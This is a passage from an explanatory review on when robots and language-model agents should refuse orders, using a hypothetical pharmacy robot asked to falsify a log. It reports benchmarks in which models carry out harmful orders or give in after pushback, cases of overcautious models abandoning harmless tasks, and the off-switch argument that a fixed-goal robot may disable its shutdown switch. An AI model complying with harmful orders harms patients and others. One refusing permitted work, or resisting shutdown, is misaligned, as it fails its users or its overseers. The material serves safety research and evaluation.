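Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving the conflict through the principle that "ought implies can", often attributed to Kant. The robot can't reach the supervisor, so it can't have a duty to get permission. They say that it may also drop the rule against giving medicine without permission, and should record its reasoning to justify itself later. But the principle gives the robot no reason to drop that rule, because it can always obey the rule by leaving the medicine in the cupboard. A hospital that wants an exception should write one,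 for example by naming a second person to call.

An order can create a clash by itself. Let a mean "the robot makes the entry", f mean "the log contains a false record", and □ mean "necessarily":

1. O¬f: the log ought not to contain a false record.
2. Oa: the robot ought to make the entry, because Mira ordered it.
3. □(a → f): making the entry would necessarily create a false record.
4. Of: from 2 and 3, the log ought to contain a false record.

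Lines 1 and 4 conflict. Line 4 follows because, in this logic, if something is obligatory, so is whatever it necessarily brings about. Briggs and Scheutz's rule keeps the robot from acting on the conflict, because an obligation to the person giving the order becomes a goal only if the robot has no permission to leave it unfulfilled.

Scheutz and Malle had started to build a practical version into their robot's software. Before the robot carries out a plan, the software compares each action with a list of forbidden ones. If it finds a match, it looks for a permissible alternative. If there isn't one, it uses the robot's moral reasoning component, if the robot has one, to assess whether leaving the action undone would be worse. The robot takes the forbidden action only if that component recommends it, and it records the alternatives it considered.

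The designer can also forbid states of the world. In the pharmacy, a forbidden state could be "the log shows a tray as signed while its label is empty". The robot would then catch Mira's order however she worded it, and could offer to record the tray as "awaiting signature" instead. But checking whether a goal would lead to a forbidden state can run forever, so the designer has to limit the search.

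If a patient having a severe allergic reaction needs the adrenaline on tray 12, the robot must either deliver an unchecked tray or leave the patient untreated. Even then, it has no reason to make a false entry, because it could record that the tray left unsigned in an emergency.

### When the robot knows more than the person

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey unsafe commands, which researchers call intelligent disobedience. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" when the light is green, but a driver is running the red light. The dog refuses because it notices a danger the owner can't see, and it can reasonably assume the owner would withdraw the command if they knew about the car. Mira's robot is in the same position if she wrongly believes she signed tray 12.

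Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, adapted the idea for a competition entry. Their example is Mohammed, a care-home resident with breathing problems and depression, who misses smoking in a home where it is forbidden. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes. The robot goes through five steps:

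1. Global objectives: it must protect the residents' physical and mental health.
2. Local objectives: Mohammed wants to relax.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how he means to relax. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. Consistency check: smoking would conflict with protecting his health, although refusing might worsen his depression.
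5. Mediation: it declines to fetch the bag and suggests gum, meditation or talking to a nurse.

Plan recognition is the weak point of this check. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that Mohammed wants cigarettes from the bag and 0.7 that he wants something else. If the probability that he insists on the bag is 0.9 when he wants cigarettes and 0.8 when he wants something else, his insistence raises the probability of cigarettes only to about 0.33. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that he may just want his phone, and that their approach assumes he puts his health first when he might prefer to smoke. The robot should ask what he needs from the bag before it refuses to bring him his own property.

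The entry is a proposal with suggested tests and doesn't present a working robot. It shows why a robot may need theory of mind to check an order. Fetching a bag, for example, seems harmless unless the robot considers what its owner plans to do with it.

### Mistake, ignorance or design

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why someone might order a robot to do something harmful. The person may misstate what they want, may not know that it is harmful, or may mean to cause harm.

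| Reason | Example from the literature | How it could apply to Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A worker misstates an instruction, and a robot contaminates food-processing machinery | She means tray 21, which she has signed, but says "tray 12" |
| Ignorance | A passenger busy with his notes tells a car to speed up, unaware of black ice | She doesn't know that a technician replaced the label |
| Design | A disgruntled employee tricks a factory robot into causing damage | She knows that the tray is unsigned and wants the log to hide it |

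The robot should refuse to make the entry in all three cases, so it doesn't have to identify the reason first. Briggs and colleagues make a similar point about an order to walk off a cliff. If the person has misunderstood the situation, an objection alerts them. If they mean to destroy the robot, refusing protects its owners. Mira's beliefs and intentions still matter for how the robot responds afterwards.

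A partner's intentions matter even more when an order looks innocent. Suppose Mira tells the robot to move tray 12 to the shelf for signed trays. This is an ordinary job and the order doesn't mention the log, but a porter who finds the tray there will deliver it. The robot has to consider which goals would explain the order. Mira may be clearing her bench, or she may want the tray delivered without a check. The robot can avoid deciding between these by offering to move the tray to a different shelf, which should satisfy Mira if she only needs the space.

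Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested how well current systems handle ordinary tasks requested for a harmful reason. In a simulated kitchen, a robot was told to do jobs such as putting cream cheese in a bowl. Instructions for the same job gave either a harmless reason or a harmful one, such as making a dog sick. The harmful reasons were implied, stated as a fact, or announced bluntly. The robot ran on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements and has no means of refusing. Three separate programs, called guards, screened the instructions for harm.

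| Reason given | Robot completed the task | Instructions flagged by the guards | Instructions people judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Harmful, implied | 95% | 0–6% | 82% |
| Harmful, stated as fact | 97% | 0–33% | 96% |
| Harmful, blunt | 95% | 92–98% | 100% |

The robot did not consider the reason. People usually recognised an implied reason, so ambiguous instructions don't fully explain why the guards failed. Making the guards more sensitive helped, but most still missed at least half of the cases where the reason was implied unless they also flagged about one in ten harmless instructions.

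A second robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the 560 runs in which the order came with a reason, whether harmful or harmless. The extra sentence itself seems to have caused the failures. A hospital that counted only how often the model carried out harmful orders would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### How language models handle harmful orders

Many newer robots rely on a language model to interpret an order, plan the steps and decide whether to object. Nobody programs the five checks into such a robot, so a hospital has to test whether the model in effect performs them.

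Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate 31 harmful robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat accepted 10, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. All four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. Some models rejected a crime by name but accepted a description of it, which suggests that they were reacting to words more than to consequences. The researchers considered a model unsafe if it failed even once, as they would a critical aircraft part.

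*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested whether language-model agents would plan hazardous household tasks. The best of nine agents rejected 10% of them, and five rejected none. *SafeMind* (2025) ran the benchmark on agents using GPT-4o. One of the comparison agents, LLM-Planner, rejected 37% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed but 13% when they were abstract.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original version, along with "constitutions", which are written rules for robots that a program can generate and amend. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, then created ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

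- 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the risk and say how a proposed action would change it.
- 287 generated videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. The model has to say when someone could last have prevented the injury.
- 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. The model has to point to objects that the robot can handle safely.

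The three leading models identified the type of risk in the written scenarios 92% of the time on average. The best score for judging an action's effect was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points worse at recognising risks in videos than in text. On the images, models broke the stated limits in 39% to 75% of cases. These results show that a model can recognise a danger described in text and still miss it when it is shown visually, though the figures are from September 2025 and newer models may do better.

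*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents this kind of testing as one of several safety layers, along with collision avoidance. According to *ARC* (2026), Google DeepMind added a version called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* also notes that this test doesn't address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. Mira's hospital would still have to decide who may order changes to the log.

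*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is the study closest to Mira's case. Each of 72 language models controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful orders that went against principles of medical ethics, such as giving a patient medicine labelled for somebody else. On average, the models violated the principles in 54% of their responses, with individual models ranging from 6% to 98%. The median was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Newer models were generally safer, but extra medical training made no significant difference overall.

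Models were less likely to refuse orders that sounded plausible, such as changing a machine's settings, than openly destructive ones. This is a concern for the pharmacy, because "record tray 12 as signed" sounds like routine paperwork. Reminding the 17 least safe models to behave responsibly reduced their average violation rate only from 90% to 85%.

Those models only had to write plans. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven recent models respond to orders in text and when they control robot arms. One of the five orders was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. In 612 trials on a real robot in which six of the models directed the position of the grippers, they refused 18% of the time. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every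 request in text but none on the real robot.

Sun and colleagues found four patterns in the real trials:

- The model was unsure what an object was, and its decision depended on that doubt.
- It misidentified the object and never noticed the hazard.
- It identified the object but didn't work out what would happen.
- It understood the action but didn't treat it as wrong.

A hospital would need to fix each problem differently. A better camera might help a robot that can't read the label on tray 12, but not one that reads the empty box correctly and makes the entry anyway.

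Models refused more often when the harm was obvious. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes the software used to run these tests, reports that four of six models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped object.

### Asking the model before it acts

The gap may exist because nothing in the robot's routine prompts the model to consider whether it should obey. Grover (2026) examined this in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, using GPT-6 Astra and a small robot arm. The software repeatedly prompted the model for the next movement towards the user's goal, and let it give up only if the goal was impossible. In 15 trials with orders such as putting a knife in a toy basket, the model never refused, and it completed the harmful task four times. The other attempts failed because the arm was clumsy.

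Grover then gave the model the opening camera images from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the order. The model's answer was no for all 15 harmful orders and yes for all 15 harmless ones. This supports making the check a separate step, as Briggs and Scheutz did. But Grover tested only one model on three obvious household hazards, using recorded images rather than a moving robot. The check might not catch an order whose harm becomes clear only while the robot is carrying it out.

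A model may also refuse an order at first and then carry it out. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven ordinary orders in scenes that contained a hazard, such as putting samples in a fridge when one was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was only for reagents. If a model declined, the operator pressed it to comply up to three times without giving new information about the hazard. Across all models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% when the model answered a question in chat to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

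When a model gave in, it usually did so after the operator's first reassurance, as the Nao did after "I will catch you". In the fridge task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked up the sample, found that it was *Salmonella* and declined. When the operator said that the fridge was fine, the model put the sample in. It gave in on nine of its ten attempts. The Nao's operator had offered to prevent the harm, but this operator only denied that there was a problem.

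The rise from chat to robot control came entirely from the three open-weight models. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never carried out an unsafe order straight away, but it often gave in to pushback. The two GPT models never gave in, and their rate of unsafe actions stayed at or below 10%. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that every model refused less when it controlled a robot. The setups may partly explain the difference. Alt's robot used ready-made skills, including one for speaking to the operator, while Grover's, for example, had to choose each movement and could stop only by giving up.

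The GPT models' caution also interfered with harmless tasks. When they controlled the arm, they left 20% and 28% of these tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models, although some of these failures came from the simulator. A pharmacy robot that often stopped to question routine orders would delay medicines, and staff might start to ignore its objections. The hospital should therefore test it with true log entries as well as false ones, and with a pharmacist who insists.

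Alt suggests a monitor that checks a robot's actions against the records before the robot carries them out. In the hospital pharmacy, the signature log software could reject any "signed" entry until the camera or the signing screen confirms a signature on the current label. The hospital then wouldn't have to rely on the model's judgement, because the entry would fail even if Mira persuaded the model to try it.

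## Deciding how much risk justifies refusal

The log software can reject a false entry if the robot can see that nobody has signed the label. Other orders leave the robot unsure. Suppose Mira tells it to take tray 12 to the ward, but glare on the label hides the signature box from the camera. The order is harmless if the label is signed, but otherwise a patient could get an unchecked medicine. The robot has to decide how likely it must be that the label is unsigned before it refuses.

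### The basic threshold

Let p be the probability that the order is harmful. Obeying a harmless order gains B, obeying a harmful one costs H, and refusing counts as 0. The expected value of obeying is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

The robot should refuse when this is below 0, which means when

p > B / (B + H)

If B is 1 and H is 9, the threshold is 0.1. The robot should then leave tray 12 where it is if there is more than a one in ten chance that the label is unsigned, even if the order is probably harmless. If H is 99, the threshold falls to 0.01.

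Doctors have long used the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have the same expected utility.

Refusing can also do damage. Suppose tray 12 holds adrenaline for an emergency, and withholding a properly signed tray would cost R. The threshold becomes

(B + R) / (B + R + H)

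With an R of 8, it rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the robot should accept much more doubt about the label.

The formula can justify almost any risk if B is large enough, which is a weakness that matters in a hospital. If a manager valued punctual deliveries at 27 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.75, and the robot would deliver trays that it estimated were probably unsigned. The hospital should therefore use the formula only when the robot is unsure of the facts, and keep the fixed rule against false entries.

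### Adding a question

The robot doesn't have to choose between obeying and refusing. It can ask Mira to turn the label towards the camera, which settles the matter. Suppose the delay costs 0.2. If the label is signed, the robot then delivers the tray and gains 1, and if not, it refuses. The expected value of asking is

(1 − p) × 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 − p

The values of the three choices for different levels of risk are:

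| Probability of harm | Obey | Ask | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0 | Obey |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.50 | −4.00 | 0.30 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.90 | −8.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Refuse |

Obeying is best when the risk is below about 0.02, asking is best from there up to 0.8, and refusing is best above 0.8. If asking a question causes a loss of c, the two limits are c/H and 1 − c/B. Similarly, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an available medical test splits the single treatment threshold into two, with testing the best choice between them.

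H appears only in the lower limit, so if the harm were ten times worse, the robot should obey only below about 0.002 but still ask up to 0.8. When the robot can ask a reliable question, a more serious harm should make it ask more often but not refuse more often.

This assumes that Mira's answer is correct. If the robot asks "Did you sign tray 12?", she may say yes because she doesn't know that a technician replaced the label. If she wrongly says yes for one in ten unsigned trays and the robot believes her, asking is worth 0.8 − 1.9p, and the upper limit on p falls from 0.8 to about 0.42. If she always says yes, asking loses 0.2 and gains nothing. The robot should ask for something it can check, such as a view of the label.

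### Getting a usable estimate of the risk

The formulas are useless if the robot never estimates p. In the robot-arm trials described earlier, Grover found that the language model mentioned harm in only 3 of the 464 calls in which it chose its next step. In two of those three, it named a precaution, such as making sure no cats were around before putting chocolate on a cat's platter, but took no step to carry it out.

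Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a program that makes the estimate first and then applies costs to it. It sorts instructions into four kinds and uses these costs:

| Robot's response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The program chooses the response with the lowest expected penalty. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the program obeys when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/19 (about 0.05), asks when the probability is between 1/19 and 0.6, and refuses above 0.6. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 rather than 1 because a person who insists may talk the robot into obeying.

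To estimate the probabilities, the program has a language model classify the instruction ten times. These votes alone work badly because the model usually gives the same answer all ten times. Every unanimous vote for "clear" then produces the same probability, so the robot either obeys all of these instructions or questions all of them. In two of the six model setups, a program that used only the votes never carried out a clear instruction without asking. Derner therefore also has the model score how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is, and combines these scores with the votes.

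Derner tuned the program on household instructions, then tested it without further tuning on new household instructions and in other settings, including a factory cell and a mobile robot. On the household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods, such as asking the model directly what to do. In the other settings, its cost was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher.

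The program carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six setups, even when a scripted person replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The simpler methods rarely carried them out either. The method that told the model the costs did so in only 4 of 852 first decisions, and the difference between that and the program's zero could be due to chance. The program was also more cautious with clear household instructions, carrying out 72% of them without asking, compared with 92% when the model decided directly.

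The test covered small models' decisions about written instructions, and no robot acted on those decisions. It still supports keeping how bad each error would be separate from the probability estimate. If a hospital decides that wrong doses are worse than it first thought, it can then change one number in the table without retraining anything.

Developers are starting to test whether robots ask for help when they should. Google DeepMind (2026) says its ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and whether it asks a human for help when it is uncertain.

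### Deferring to a person who may be wrong

When a robot asks a person what to do, it relies on that person's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when this makes sense. The paper starts with the worry that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no desire to survive. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if someone switches it off.

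In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

| Robot's choice | If the person would allow it | If the person would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

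Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A person who always knows what is good for them would allow the action only when it is worth +10. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The extra 4 comes from avoiding the bad outcome, so a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the person has a reason not to disable its off switch.

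If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that acting is a mistake in this example. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large and acting is more likely to be good than bad, the robot should defer if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

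An overconfident robot may act alone when it should defer to a person. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.95 when the correct value is 0.6, it will defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. With a person who errs 10% of the time, it will act alone and get an average payoff of 2, when waiting would have got 5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this conclusion for people who sometimes choose badly, since they can rely on the robot in its model to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

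A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also accept that some people are poor judges. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

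Their model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, someone who chooses wrongly 12% of the time between +10 and −10 would choose wrongly about 45% of the time between +1 and −1. If both choices have a 0.6 chance of a good outcome, the robot should defer on the large one and act alone on the small one. This assumption may not hold on a ward, where an emergency can make people more likely to err when the stakes are highest.

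### When obedience beats the robot's own estimate

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person responds, but Mira usually gives an order first. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate.

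Suppose past orders have made the robot 90% sure that Mira wants ward 3 to get its trays first, but today she tells it to start with ward 5. If she names the wrong ward one time in five, the probability that she really wants ward 3 is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The second robot would go to ward 3. If she named the wrong ward only one time in twenty, the probability would fall to about 0.32, and the robot would obey.

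Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

The robot's model of the person may be wrong, though. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. If Mira sent the robot to ward 5 because a patient there needs insulin before lunch, but its model contains only distances and the number of trays, it would mistake a good order for a slip. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure whether mealtimes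 matter should therefore include them in the model.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something:

1. It obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. If its choice often differs from the order, it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own estimate.

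A robot can estimate a person's preferences by finding those that make the person's past orders most likely. If its model is correct, such a robot will almost always agree with a first order, because some set of preferences would make that order the best one. Frequent disagreement with first orders suggests that the person cares about something the robot can't represent.

For now, Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience. That makes sense for choosing between wards, where Mira knows more than the robot and a mistake wastes a few minutes. Their robot also cannot ask questions, whereas the pharmacy robot could ask "Ward 5 before ward 3 today?" instead of acting on its 69% estimate.

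### Why these models don't cover harm to others

Both models assume that the robot's only goal is the good of the person giving the orders. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states this directly as a principle that the robot's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. When the model includes only one person, "human preferences" means that person's preferences.

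Mira's order to record tray 12 as signed shows the problem with a robot that serves only its partner's preferences. If she wants to leave on time and doesn't care about the log, the false entry benefits her, so the robot would make it. Waiting for her approval wouldn't prevent this, because she gave the order.

A designer could let U include the patients' good as well. But the argument for deferring also depends on the person objecting when the action is bad. Suppose the payoffs are still +10 and −10, but the −10 now falls on a patient and Mira would approve the action either way. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once, because her answer doesn't depend on whether the action would harm the patient.

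Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the person in their game could, at the extreme, represent all of humanity. Harm to a patient would then count, but nobody on the ward can answer on everyone's behalf. The robot would do better to consult someone with a reason to protect the patient, such as a second pharmacist. The basic threshold is a better starting point for orders that could harm others, because H can include harm to anyone.

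### A simulated test of refusal

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, introduced the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulation in which a robot receives a series of orders, some of them risky. Before each response, the robot has this information:

- a noisy estimate of the order's risk
- its current threshold for refusing
- how pleasant or unpleasant the person's mood is, and how agitated they are
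- how much the person trusts it
- what kind of person they are, for example cautious or impatient.

It then chooses one of seven actions. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a neutral explanation, with an empathic explanation, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the risk estimate.

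After each step, the simulation updates the person's trust:

new trust = (1 − λ) × trust + a × safe − b × violation + c × explained

The last three terms show, in order, whether the outcome was safe, whether the robot caused harm, and whether it explained a refusal. Each is 1 if yes and 0 if no. The weights a, b and c set how much each event matters, and λ is the rate at which trust fades.

Kuzmenko and Shvai based the simulated reactions on a study of 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine. Each participant read ten short scenarios in which someone gave a robot a risky order, such as to lift a crate too heavy for it. The robot complied, refused with empathy, or refused and suggested something safer. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

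Every order in the study was clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot refuses a harmless order. Participants never saw a plain refusal or a clarifying question, so the effects of those two responses in the simulation are largely assumptions.

Four versions of the robot learned by trial and error, earning rewards for progress and losing them for harm. The first used a standard learning method, and the second added a memory of earlier steps. The third had a mask that blocked unsafe actions, such as complying when the risk was high. The fourth had a limit on how much harm it could cause. Kuzmenko and Shvai tested all four with the four kinds of people from training, then with three new kinds under changed conditions, such as noisier risk estimates.

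| Version | Harm, familiar | Harm, changed | Refusals per episode, familiar | Refusals per episode, changed | Trust, familiar | Trust, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Masked | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Limited harm | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

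"Harm" is the share of risky orders that the robot obeyed and that then caused harm. With new people and changed conditions, harm rose about sixfold even though the robots refused 1.5 to 2 times as often. A pharmacy robot that worked well with Mira could do much worse with a new pharmacist, and more refusals wouldn't prove that it was careful enough.

These percentages understate how often the robots obeyed risky orders because they count only the times when harm resulted. With the most cautious person in training, an obeyed risky order caused harm only 20% of the time, so each recorded harm corresponds to about five such orders. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that masking "eliminates unsafe compliance", but their own figures of 1.3% and 8.3% contradict this.

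In a separate test, the standard version ran without the options to clarify and to propose an alternative. In familiar conditions, harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The F1 score, which is high only if the robot refuses most of the orders it should and few of those it shouldn't, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. In changed conditions, harm rose from 9.9% to 12.5% and trust fell from 0.46 to 0.36, while refusals dropped from 27.9 to 19.3 per episode.

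This fits the calculation with the label, in which asking a question with a small penalty was the best choice over most of the range. The project's web page, also called *When Robots Say No*, goes further, stating that removing these options hurt both safety and trust the most. That is wrong for trust, which fell further, to 0.29 in changed conditions, when the person's mood was hidden from the robot.

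### A threshold that moves the wrong way

The Gym adjusts the robot's refusal threshold, τ, to the person's trust and mood:

τ = τ₀ + k₁ × (1 − trust) + k₂ × (1 − mood)

Trust and mood are best at 1, and the adjusted threshold must stay between 0 and 1. The starting value τ₀ is normally 0.5. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold and so makes refusal more likely. But their simplest rule refuses when the estimated risk is above the threshold, and another rule uses the adjusted threshold the same way, so a higher threshold makes refusal less likely under these rules.

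Suppose k₁ is 0.5, the person's mood is 1, and the estimated risk is 0.7. If the person trusts the robot fully, the threshold is 0.5 and the robot refuses. If trust is only 0.4, the threshold is 0.8 and the robot obeys. To get the effect Kuzmenko and Shvai describe, the formula should subtract the two terms instead of adding them. The simulation also uses this threshold to judge whether a refusal was justified, so the F1 scores may contain the same error.

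Even with the signs corrected, the formula would be a poor guide for the pharmacy, because the danger to a patient from tray 12 doesn't depend on Mira's mood. Her mood should affect the decision only if it changes one of the quantities in the basic rule, for example if she is rushing and therefore more likely to have missed the signature. The effect of a refusal on her trust should mainly influence how the robot words it.

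If the risk estimate is a probability of harm, a starting threshold of 0.5 is correct only when B equals H, meaning that a harmful mistake is as bad as a missed benefit. With the pharmacy's B of 1 and H of 9, the robot should start from 0.1. In the Gym's own tests, the rule with a fixed threshold allowed harm on 25.8% of risky orders, compared with 0.5% for a learned version that refused almost twice as often.

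## Wording the refusal

Once the robot has decided to refuse Mira's order, it has to tell her. The log software will reject the false entry whatever the robot says, but a badly worded refusal could still do harm. If Mira doesn't realise the robot has refused, she may leave believing the log shows a signature. If she hears the wrong reason, she may try to get round the refusal, for instance by asking a colleague to type the entry.

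The robot therefore has to refuse clearly to make the entry, give the true reason, and avoid implying that the order was acceptable. It also has to keep Mira willing to work with it afterwards. These aims can conflict. "No, that would be falsifying a record" is hard to misunderstand, but it could humiliate her in front of a technician, especially if she gave the order by mistake. "Let's see about that later" spares her feelings but suggests that the robot might make the entry later.

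### Face and the four politeness strategies

Linguists analyse this conflict using the idea of face, the public self-image that people want to maintain. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 theory, positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act freely. An order threatens the recipient's negative face, while refusing it on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave it, because the refusal expresses disapproval of what they wanted.

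Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, describe four strategies that people use when they have to say something face-threatening. A robot could use them to refuse Mira's order as follows:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | States the refusal directly, with no softening | "No. It would be wrong to record tray 12 as signed." |
| Positive politeness | Appeals to friendship or to belonging to the same group | "Come on, Mira, you and I are more careful than that, aren't we?" |
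| Negative politeness | Uses formal language, apologies and rules | "I'm sorry. The pharmacy does not record unsigned trays as signed." |
| Off record | Hints, and leaves the listener to work out the meaning | "Well, that's a surprising thing to ask." |

The "negative" in negative politeness refers to negative face, not rudeness. The strategy respects negative face, here by presenting the refusal as a general rule instead of the robot's attempt to control Mira. Mott and colleagues class bald-on-record language and negative politeness as direct, and the other two strategies as indirect.

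### Whether an objection can change someone's mind

In a 2014 study by Briggs and Scheutz, a humanoid robot responded to people's orders with verbal protests and displays of distress. The protests made people less likely to go through with the task. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a small humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one. In the initial results, a humanoid appearance made no significant difference to how people behaved or how much agency they attributed to the robot.

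The robots in that work spoke aloud, so the voice might have mattered more than the argument. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested this in *When Robots Object* and concluded that a protest in words can be useful even if the robot doesn't speak it. The pharmacy robot could therefore show its refusal on a screen when the room is noisy or when saying it aloud would embarrass Mira.

The refusal should not include a display of distress. The display might persuade her, but it would give her a false reason, since the entry could hurt a patient, not the robot. She might also learn to ignore such displays once she realised that insisting did the robot no harm.

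### Questions that suggest willingness

A robot can weaken a norm by asking a clarifying question about an order that violates it, even if the robot then refuses. Many dialogue systems ask for clarification as soon as they detect that an order is ambiguous, before they check whether it is acceptable. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, gives the example of a robot told to punch "the student". The robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, and refuses when the answer is Alice. The refusal comes too late, because the question has already implied that the robot would punch one of them, and the robot still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

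Jackson explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, under which people ask only for information that is relevant and necessary. If the robot would refuse whichever student the person named, it doesn't need the answer, but a listener who assumes the robot is being cooperative will conclude that the answer matters.

Jackson and Tom Williams tested the effect in two experiments, published in 2018 and 2019. In the first, 60 people read about a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. Half imagined telling it to inspect "the computer", and the others imagined telling it to destroy "the computer". In both cases, the robot asked which one. In the second, 58 people watched a video of a similar exchange, in which a person told Pepper either to inspect a computer or to knock it over.

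Participants rated how permissible the damage would be, and how permissible they thought the robot considered it, before and after the exchange on a scale from 1 to 7. In the video experiment, both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the harmful order, which is a large effect for one short question. The written version gave similar results.

These experiments don't show whether the robot caused the change. The two groups heard different orders as well as different questions, so people might have become more tolerant because a seemingly reasonable person gave the harmful order. Jackson acknowledges this and adds that repeated exposure to the idea may have had an effect. The experiments also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether anyone would behave differently or how long the change would last.

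Jackson and Williams then built a remedy into a robot's software. When an order is ambiguous, the robot does the following:

1. It lists the possible meanings of the order.
2. It simulates carrying out each one, to check whether that would be possible and whether it would involve a forbidden action or state.
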